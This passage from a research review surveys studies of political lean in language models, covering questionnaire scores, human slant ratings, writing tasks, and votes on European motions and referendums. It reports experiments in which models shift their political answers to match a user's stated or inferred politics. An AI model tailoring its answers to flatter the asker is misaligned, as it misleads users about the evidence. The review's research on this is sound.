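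The team that sampled the 300 combinations also checked whether a few heavily weighted statements produced the lean. They measured the share of each model's top answers that pointed left on economic statements and libertarian on social ones, where chance would give 50%. The largest Gemma model scored 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones, and the largest Qwen model scored 67% and 69%. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both. The lean in the large models is therefore spread over many statements, although around three in ten of their answers point the other way.

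The same paper reconstructed the test's secret scoring rule, which makes it possible to estimate how much chance affects a single sitting. Someone answering at random would average zero over many sittings, but their economic score on any one sitting would typically be about two points from zero. A single score of −2 is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a political leaning. Rozado's average is much stronger evidence because it pools 240 sittings.

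### Are people any more consistent?

People also change their answers when a question changes. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared models with 165 people, using questions that GPT-4 wrote on more than 300 topics. They measured how much answers varied between paraphrases of a question and between related questions on one topic. On their scale, 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means complete reversals. Across related questions, people averaged 0.29 and the large version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Large models were also at least as consistent as people across paraphrases.

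This weakens the claim that models are too unstable to have any political tendency, but the comparison favours the models. It treated a person's answer as a full yes or no, but a model's answer as a set of probabilities, which can shift slightly without reversing. A model that always put 50% on each option would look perfectly consistent while favouring neither side. Consistency also varied by topic. Llama 3's inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. Political tests include many controversial subjects like euthanasia, so a model's average over uncontroversial topics is weak evidence of how steady its test answers will be.

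*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many of the studies have poor methods, but argues that a left lean must exist because so many papers report one. Agreement between papers is only convincing if they don't share the same errors. Ten papers that put the same 62 statements to GPT-3.5 with similar prompts could all be wrong for the same reason. The studies that varied the wording, questionnaire and option order are stronger evidence, and they still found the lean in tuned models.

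### The person the model infers

Averaging over many wordings cannot remove an influence that all of them share. Nearly all of these prompts look like part of a survey or an experiment, so a model might infer that the asker is the sort of person who runs them and tailor its answers to that person, which would be sycophancy.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first gave each model the Political Compass Test, the 25 typology questions and the 1,540 poll questions with no introduction. All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions. They scored the compass statements from −2 (left) to +2 (right), and the models' averages ran from −0.42 for Llama to −1.23 for DeepSeek and Gemini. On the typology questions, the averages ran from −0.18 to −0.70.

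They then used the 500 poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, along with the other two tests, and varied only what the asker said about themselves. One introduction read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another said "progressive Democrat" instead of "conservative Republican". None of the introductions mentioned an issue. The two stages together produced 30,990 responses.

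| Introduction | Poll questions on which the model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans (range across six models) | Replies that named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

For a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. All six models became closer to Republicans on most of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 changed most, and ended closer to Democrats on only 14–15% of them. On the compass statements, five of the six also crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed to the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. For a progressive Democrat, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats rose by only 10 to 17 points.

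The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on the 30 most divisive questions. Before answering, each model had to name the option the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt included no introduction, the models named the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual test prompt already implies an asker who would like a left-wing answer, so the score partly reflects the model adjusting its answers to suit that asker.

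The asker also influences models' answers outside multiple-choice tests. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on short invented news items that contained evidence for both sides. When given a description of the user's political group but no opinion from the user, all 13 shifted towards that group's politics. On a scale from −10 to +10, the most responsive models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved by up to 9 points for right-wing users and 7 for left-wing ones.

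The instructions in that study told the model it was writing an analysis for this user, which invites some tailoring. Other models scored the responses, and when Fu and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings for 100 responses from a related condition, the correlation was a moderate 0.63. The models that responded most to a group label tended to respond least to a stated opinion, which complicates the idea that some models are simply more sycophantic than others. Kimi K2.5 even moved away from the opinions users gave.

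### How much of the lean does the asker explain?

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift towards conservatives was eight times as large as the shift towards progressives. A ceiling effect can explain most of this difference, without any special tendency to please conservatives. A model that is already closer to Democrats on about 74% of the questions can move at most 26 points further left but 74 points to the right. If the middle of each range in the table is used as a rough average, the progressive introduction moved the models through 58% of the room available on the left, and the conservative introduction moved them through 61% of the room on the right. Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since models commenting on balanced news items had room to move in both directions and did so.

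The rightward shift was about eight times the leftward shift, 0.081 against 0.010, measured by the distance between a model's answers and each party's answers. This distance stays above zero for a model that always picks one option. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the models' distance from Democrats did not fall under the progressive introduction. The asymmetry appeared in every model, but the ratio is unreliable because the leftward shift it divides by is so close to zero.

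They accept the ceiling explanation and use it to argue against a rival one, that training has made models resist conservative cues. If that were so, the models furthest to the left should have moved least for a conservative. Those models moved most, with a correlation of 0.80 between a model's initial lean and its shift. This is suggestive, but with six models it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the correlation also arises because a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

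A ceiling explains why the shifts differ in size, but not why the models start on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel's argument about that starting point depends on reading the shifts as accommodation, and the models may instead have been following an instruction. A model could easily read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Models responded strongly to such requests in the compass study. One Gemma model's economic score went from −2.7 to +6.9 when its instructions gave it a free-market persona, and to −7.4 with a Marxist one.

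Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, tried to separate the two explanations. They gave six commercial models statements from 11 German elections, along with the details of a leading politician. The details began with either "I am", which describes the asker, or "You are", which assigns the model a role. The answers shifted in much the same way with both wordings. When the asker claimed to be Friedrich Merz of the Christian Democrats, for example, agreement with his party rose by 8.7 percentage points. Batzner and colleagues think "personalization" describes this better than sycophancy.

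The distinction may not matter much to anyone worried about how a chatbot treats conservative users, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the original scores. If the introductions worked as role instructions, a prompt without one assigns no role, and the large shifts are weak evidence of where the left-wing answers came from. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that instruction-following almost certainly plays some part, but argue that it can't explain everything, because the models named the Democratic answer as the expected one even without an introduction.

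That 75% figure also has an alternative explanation. A model that tends to favour the Democratic option might predict that a reasonable asker wants to hear that option, just as people often assume that others share their views. Each model gave its prediction and its own answer in the same reply, so the experiment can't show which influenced the other. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's account of its answers may not match the process that produced them.

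Two of the study's smaller experiments suggest that models' assumptions about who is asking explain only part of their political lean. In the first, models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But the models placed this person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. In the second, the asker was introduced as an academic researcher. This changed the poll results by no more than five points, as one would expect if the models already assumed such an asker.

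In the second experiment, the asker was an ordinary American, a retiree who had received the survey by post, or a student doing homework. The models' lean barely changed, though replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed much of it if models lean left mainly to suit an academic. Their average distance from Democrats' answers rose by 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, and fell by 0.008 for the student. For the conservative Republican, it rose by 0.47 on the same questions. This experiment can't exclude the possibility that models attribute left-wing expectations to anyone who doesn't declare their politics. But the lean would then appear with most such askers, and it would be hard to dismiss as a product of academic testing.

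Törnberg and Schimmel call the initial lean real because it appeared in all six models and on three different questionnaires. They add that agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 statements on the Political Compass Test and the left-wing answer to only 20. A mild tendency to agree would therefore move a model's score to the right, yet these models scored on the left. That argument works only for models inclined to agree, since a tendency to disagree would move the score to the left. The poll questions are better evidence that the lean is real, because most of them don't ask for agreement and the models' answers are compared with those Democrats and Republicans gave.

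### What a score can support

Under the usual prompts, when the asker says nothing about their politics, most of the larger tuned models give answers that average left of centre across different questionnaires, wordings, languages and option orders. This doesn't hold for base models, whose apparent leaning can change with a single phrase, or for very small models, whose answers may not depend on the statements at all. Models that usually decline to choose need a separate description, because the answers they give when forced to choose can differ from their ordinary ones.

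The results do not support the idea that a model has a single fixed political position. A model that is closer to Democrats on three-quarters of divisive questions can be closer to Republicans on most of them after one sentence from the user. Rewording the prompt also moved GPT-3.5 by 1.7 points on the economic scale and 2.5 on the social scale, so a one-point difference between two models, or between two versions of the same model, could easily come from the prompts. To show that a new version has moved towards the centre, researchers would need to test both versions with the same range of wordings and users.

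These limits apply equally to results that suggest little political bias. A developer could report a score near zero for a model that gives left-wing answers to some users and right-wing answers to others.

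## Does the lean appear in ordinary answers and on real votes?

People usually ask chatbots to explain an issue or draft a letter, rather than to rate their agreement with 62 statements. A questionnaire can't score the several paragraphs they get in reply. Researchers have therefore tested models on tasks closer to everyday use, such as open questions and essays, and have had them vote on proposals that parliaments and electorates actually decided. The American studies still find a left lean. But a Swedish study placed most models near the middle of that country's politics, and models moved from the left towards the centre when they voted on Swiss referendums.

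### How Americans rate the answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked Americans to judge which models' answers were slanted. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Respondents then compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

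On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second among both parties. The averages for Google and DeepSeek did not differ significantly from neutral. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later run, from late summer 2025, in which Grok had become the most left-leaning of the major models. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models he compares.

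The Democrats' ratings matter most here. Many Democrats saw a slant towards their own side, so neither Republican grievance nor a tendency to treat one's own opinions as neutral can explain the whole result. The ratings don't measure how far the answers were from the average voter's position, because respondents were judging how an answer sounded.

One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba called for abolishing it because "human life is always valuable", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents rated that answer as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini, which set out strong arguments on both sides, as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

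Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. The models then used more words like "complex" and "balance", and respondents, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the answers. Respondents trusted these answers more and thought they were better. In the later run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers well above slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party.

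A single instruction can reduce the perceived slant, which suggests that much of it comes from models' default answers rather than an inability to present the other side. However, cautious wording can make an answer sound balanced without changing what it recommends. Hall also warns that readers may see a slant in a factually correct answer, and that neutral answers can favour the status quo.

### The Washington Post's test

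In June 2026, the Washington Post put the same set of questions to six newer models. It told them to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model.

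| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya with "conservative principles". Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by one question, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22.

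The Post also asked each question five times and had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, classify the answers. The model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. This shows that another rater could apply the reporter's categories consistently, but not that the categories were right. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products.

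*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, tests that objection by removing the Post's conditions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

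The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Removing them is fair, because most Republicans also oppose conquest, so a model that argues only against it isn't showing a left lean.

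The word limit is a weaker objection. A limit forces a model to leave something out, but it doesn't determine which side's arguments the model drops. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 24 times and only right-leaning ones once. Some of those 24 answers were to fringe questions, but a one-sided question set can't explain why Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time. The Post's test therefore gives some evidence of which side GPT-5.5 chooses when space is short. It is a poor guide to how often users get one-sided answers, because few users ask for 30-word answers.

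The Post also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the LessWrong article suggests that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side. The differences in its follow-up experiments were in the direction this would predict, but within the margin of error. If the suggestion is right, it also applies to Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, which used the same instructions with a longer word limit.

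An answer can mention both sides and still favour one. In the LessWrong article, two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored responses for this. At least some preference for the left appeared in 73% of GPT-5.5's responses and 30% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Only 21% of GPT-5.5's responses failed to give right-leaning arguments substantive consideration. A critic of ChatGPT could therefore correctly quote the article's 73%, which counts any preference, while a defender could correctly quote its 16%, which counts only missing arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic made both the scoring models and the models being scored, so a slant common to a company's models could have affected the result.

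### Essays, posts and speeches

The Post's questions invite an opinion. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead uses requests for writing help, based on ones that people typed into chatbots. It combines 3,916 templates made from those requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues. Each issue appears in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", which gives 2,490,576 prompts.

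They ran a sample of 1,000 templates on eight models available in November 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also scored all the texts, including its own, on a five-point scale from purely in favour to purely against. On 500 texts that humans had also labelled, Llama sometimes confused "purely" with "mostly" but almost never mistook an argument in favour for one against.

GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues. On 111 of these, it was consistently for or against. Some of those stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. The model was nearly always neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans.

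To compare the texts with the views of each party's voters, Röttger and colleagues used 20 issues on which visitors to the website iSideWith had voted. They scored each issue from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 from those of Democrats and 0.8 from those of Republicans.

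iSideWith's visitors are volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. As in Santurkar and colleagues' poll comparison, a model that keeps giving the same answer can also look extreme when its view is common. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The finding that models were more extreme than either party's voters on 10 issues needs reading with this in mind. Which party the models were closer to is the sturdier result.

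Users can usually override the default. When asked, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote a positive text on 167 of the 212 issues and a negative one on 197. It was harder to steer when its default stance was strong. A conservative who asks for a speech against gender-inclusive language will therefore probably get one, but someone who asks for a speech "about" it will probably get one in favour.

### The same method in Sweden

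Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, translated 77 of these templates into Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined the templates with 107 issues, most from online voter questionnaires, and sent the prompts to six models. They collected 148,302 responses, a small share of them blank. In Chalmers University of Technology's accompanying press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bastiaan Bruinsma concludes that the models do not support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

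The team scored each text from +2, purely in favour of a proposal, to −2, purely against. The questionnaires supplied the parties' positions on 97 issues, as +2, +1, −1 or −2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their scores:

distance = (|m₁ − p₁| + |m₂ − p₂| + … + |m₉₇ − p₉₇|) / 97

Here m is the model's average score on an issue and p is the party's position. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the distances were so similar that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, was 1.48 from the Social Democrats, 1.60 from the centre-right Moderates, and 1.72 from both the socialist Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats, which are at opposite ends of the spectrum.

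Grok was the one partial exception. It was equally close to the Moderates and the Social Democrats, at a distance of 1.49 from each, and was further right than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.2, while the other five averaged almost exactly 0.

The study's method makes it easy for a model to end up in the middle. A neutral prompt in *IssueBench* names a topic, whereas the Swedish prompts contain a proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that follows it will argue in favour. None of the six models argued against the proposal in most of its texts on any of the 107 issues, even though the proposals included leaving the EU and raising taxes on the rich.

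Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals pull in opposite political directions. A model that supports whatever proposal is in the prompt will agree with every party some of the time, and so look centrist.

The distance formula adds a second difficulty. A balanced text scores 0, so it is 1 point from a party that agrees with the proposal and 2 points from a party that completely agrees. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever its politics. This matters particularly for the GPT model because, on 77 of the 107 issues, most of its texts were balanced.

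So the Swedish study is good evidence that these models don't follow one party's programme when asked to write about a proposal, but much weaker evidence that they have no lean. The labels are also provisional, because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them and the team had not yet finished checking a sample of 540 by hand.

### Motions in three parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) compared models' votes with those of political parties on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian one and 2,480 from the Spanish one. They kept only the part of each motion that calls for action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. The models had to vote for or against each motion, with the option to abstain only on the Spanish ones, which left no room for a balanced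 answer.

In all three countries, the models voted most like the left-wing parties. They agreed least with parties on the right, such as the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several small open models, all much weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

A second analysis of the same votes made the models look more moderate. Political scientists have rated European parties on economic and social scales. Chen and colleagues worked out how parties' votes relate to these ratings and used that relationship to place the models. Compared with Dutch parties, the models were centre-left on economics. On the social scale they scored about 5 to 6, close to moderate or mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2.

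The two analyses may differ partly because some parties support more motions than others. A model that voted for almost every motion would agree most often with parties that do the same, regardless of the motions' content. High agreement with a left-wing opposition party could then reflect a general tendency to vote for motions, and the low agreement with right-wing parties could have the same cause if those parties reject more of them.

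Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They presented each motion again with a party's name attached and measured how the model's support changed. Suppose a model backs 60 of 100 motions when no party is named, but only 48 when the PVV is named as the proposer. Its score for the PVV is then −12. Since the motions are identical, the party's name must have caused the change.

In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less favourable to motions when they were attributed to right-wing parties, and this was the most consistent pattern across models. But a small Mistral model became less favourable to motions attributed to nearly every Norwegian party, and Llama 2 became more favourable to motions attributed to every Spanish party. Changing the label doesn't change a motion's merits, so these shifts are better evidence of unequal treatment than a left-leaning average, which could come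 from agreeing with left-wing parties on the merits of their motions.

### Swiss referendums

Swiss voters decide on national proposals up to four times a year, and the government sends them a booklet explaining each one. Barmettler found that the 66 models he tested leaned left on the Smartvote questionnaire. He also gave nine leading models the summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time in the main test, which left eight models. He compared their votes with each party's published recommendations.

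On the questionnaire, these eight models mostly agreed less with a party the further right it was. The average correlation between a party's position and a model's agreement with it was −0.77. On the referendums the average was +0.34, and the correlation rose for all eight models. Five of them agreed most with the Centre party on the referendums. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was 6 points lower. Barmettler cautions that the size of these drops partly reflects the switch from a four-point scale to yes or no.

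He suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific law with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less often. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six models voted yes on roughly half of the proposals or more, so a general reluctance to change can't explain their shift away from the left.

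Some models may have known the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for comparisons with the popular vote, but argues that it can't explain the shift towards centrist parties. It could if those parties win more referendums than parties at either end of the spectrum, because a model that reproduces the outcomes will agree with each party about as often as that party wins. GPT-5.4 may therefore appear centrist mostly because it memorised the results.

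Barmettler tested for memorisation by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Models did not match the results significantly less often on the later votes, but there were few of these, with only eight each for Llama and Command A. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for Grok's answers, which matched the outcome on only 60% of proposals.

Some models' answers also depended on the language of the booklet. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 38% in Italian. The language a Swiss citizen chose could therefore affect Mistral's advice more than whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

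### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | Comparison group | Who scored the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Open questions | Readers' own sense of neutral | 10,007 Americans | Left for nearly all models |
| Washington Post (Schaul) | Answers of up to 30 words | American left and right arguments | A reporter, with a model as a check | Left for five of six models |
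| Röttger and colleagues | Writing about a topic | Democratic and Republican voters | Llama 3.1 70B | Closer to Democrats |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing about a proposal | Eight Swedish parties | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Near the middle, Grok further right |
| Chen and colleagues | Votes on motions | Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties | None needed | Left or centre-left |
| Barmettler | Votes on referendums | Six Swiss parties | None needed | Centre |

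Who scores the answers seems to explain little of the disagreement about which way models lean, since members of the public, a reporter and a model all found a left lean in American answers. The choice of scorer does affect how large the lean appears, as the 16% and 73% for GPT-5.5 show. Hall adds that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, which is a weakness of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own products.

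The comparison group matters more. GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care, one national programme for everyone, which the Post reasonably counted as left-leaning in the United States. In Sweden and Britain, an essay supporting tax-funded health care would be broadly centrist. Taxes already pay for most Swedish health care, and none of the 107 proposals in the Swedish study would end that. One would have central government take over the health service, and another would give dental care the same subsidy as other care.

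Bruinsma and colleagues say this kind of difference is one reason their results look more centrist than the American ones. It can't be the whole reason, because models also leaned left on party questionnaires in Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, where public support for the welfare state is broad too. In Barmettler's study, the same models looked left-wing on one test and centrist on another, though the country and its parties were the same.

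The remaining possibility is that the lean depends on the task. Models lean furthest left when they have to take a side on a short statement or question and the prompt doesn't assign one. The lean is harder to see when the prompt supplies a position, as in Sweden, or when a model has space to present both sides. Barmettler predicts that specific proposals with visible costs will move models to the right in any country. The parliamentary results don't settle this, because Chen and colleagues removed the passages explaining the reasons for each motion, which left text much like a questionnaire statement. Running the eight models from the Swiss test on full motions that were passed or rejected after their training ended would test the prediction without the results being in their training data.

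## Where does the lean come from?

American, European and Chinese companies have all produced models that lean left on some of these tests, so one company's politics can't be the whole explanation. The lean could start in pretraining, if the text a base model learns from contains more left-wing writing than right-wing writing. It could arise in tuning, from the example answers a model learns to imitate or the preferences of the annotators who rate its answers. Company rules on bias, offence or neutrality could also produce it. Some political questions depend partly on facts, so a model that has learned to be accurate may agree with whichever party has the facts right.

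These causes can combine. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one cause and hold the others fixed, which outsiders can't do with the leading commercial models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small open models.

### The text a model learns from

An early experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), showed that training on political text can shift a model's political leaning. The researchers further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing writing from news sites or Reddit, then tested each version with the Political Compass Test. Left-wing text generally moved the models towards the left and libertarian ends, and right-wing text moved them the other way. Left-wing Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were small. On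 average, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. RoBERTa doesn't write replies, so Feng and colleagues had it fill in a missing verb and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". They also deliberately used one-sided collections of extra text, whereas developers pretrain on a mixture. Without the extra text, the 14 models they tested fell in all four quadrants of the political compass.

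In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training text of three open model families and had other language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
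| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Tuning OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Tuning OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by the widest margin in the tuning data. In a check on news articles, the labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

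Ceron and colleagues also gave each collection a score on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it, so 75 supporting documents and 25 opposing ones give a score of +0.5. These scores correlated strongly with the models' stances, at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and rose only to 0.93 to 0.96 after tuning.

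That pattern suggests the lean was present before tuning, but it is based on only eight issues. The four pretraining collections were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's stances would probably match even text it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues accept that their correlations don't establish a cause. On topics from US Supreme Court cases, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings and their tuning data.

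### Comparing base models with tuned ones

If tuning creates the lean, base models should lack it, but a centrist score alone doesn't show that they do. Base models' answers often don't depend on the question, which can be enough to make their scores look centrist. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), for example, the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions.

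*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) dealt with part of this problem by reversing the answer options. It excluded one base model whose choices depended entirely on their order. The other three base models mostly gave the same answers in either order. On questions from a large survey of American voters, they scored near the political centre, except for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After tuning, all three scored close to strong Democrats. Faulborn and colleagues also found that tuned models were to the left of their base versions.

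Open-ended answers give a similar result. In *The Politics of AI*, a report for the British think tank Centre for Policy Studies, Rozado (2024) asked 24 models to write about European politics and had GPT-4o-mini score the sentiment of each text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). His summary, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, gives these averages.

| Subject | Base models: left, right | Gap | Tuned models: left, right | Gap |
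|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | +0.09, −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71, +0.15 | 0.56 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21, −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79, +0.24 | 0.55 |
| Extreme ideologies | −0.18, −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06, −0.77 | 0.83 |

The tuned models wrote more warmly than the base models about parties on both sides, but the difference was much larger for the left, so their gap between left and right was two to four times as wide. The base models already favoured the left slightly. Rozado notes that they often wrote incoherently, and a scorer may well rate incoherent text as neutral, so their true gap may be wider than the measured one. When he asked for EU policy recommendations, the base models' answers were again mildly left of centre, and the tuned models' answers were further left. A model he tuned on right-wing text gave right-wing answers, so tuning can also reverse the lean.

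Bladon and Bent (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, though they test a different kind of political preference. They gave seven base models and their tuned versions short accounts of clashes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's base model, Qwen 2.5, was close to even on China, while its tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Both versions put almost all their probability on the two permitted answers, so the base model's neutrality wasn't a failure to answer. But Bladon and Bent can't rule out that base models have hidden preferences that this kind of question doesn't reveal.

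Pretraining can affect a model's values even after tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models, using the same amount of rating data from the same source, and found that differences between the base models' values persisted. So tuning may amplify a weak lean from pretraining rather than create a new one.

A shift after tuning does not prove that the political content of the tuning data caused it. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tuned one version of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers changed substantially, but mostly in similar ways and with no clear direction. Kamal and colleagues found that training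 on non-political data also moved compass scores. A convincing experiment therefore needs a comparison model tuned on similar data with different politics.

### Does training for truth produce a lean?

Developers also train models to be truthful. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training has political effects. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair matched on topic and similar in style and length. Three existing reward models, all trained on human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

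Those preferences might have reflected annotators' politics, so Fulay and colleagues instead trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out falsehoods, and simple facts generated by GPT-4 and Gemini. For each dataset, they trained five models at each of three sizes of the base model Pythia. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

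A keyword search found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and Fulay and colleagues removed it before training. They also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, such as using fewer negatives. A crude model that learned only from short word sequences showed a similar lean on the generated facts, but not on the other three datasets.

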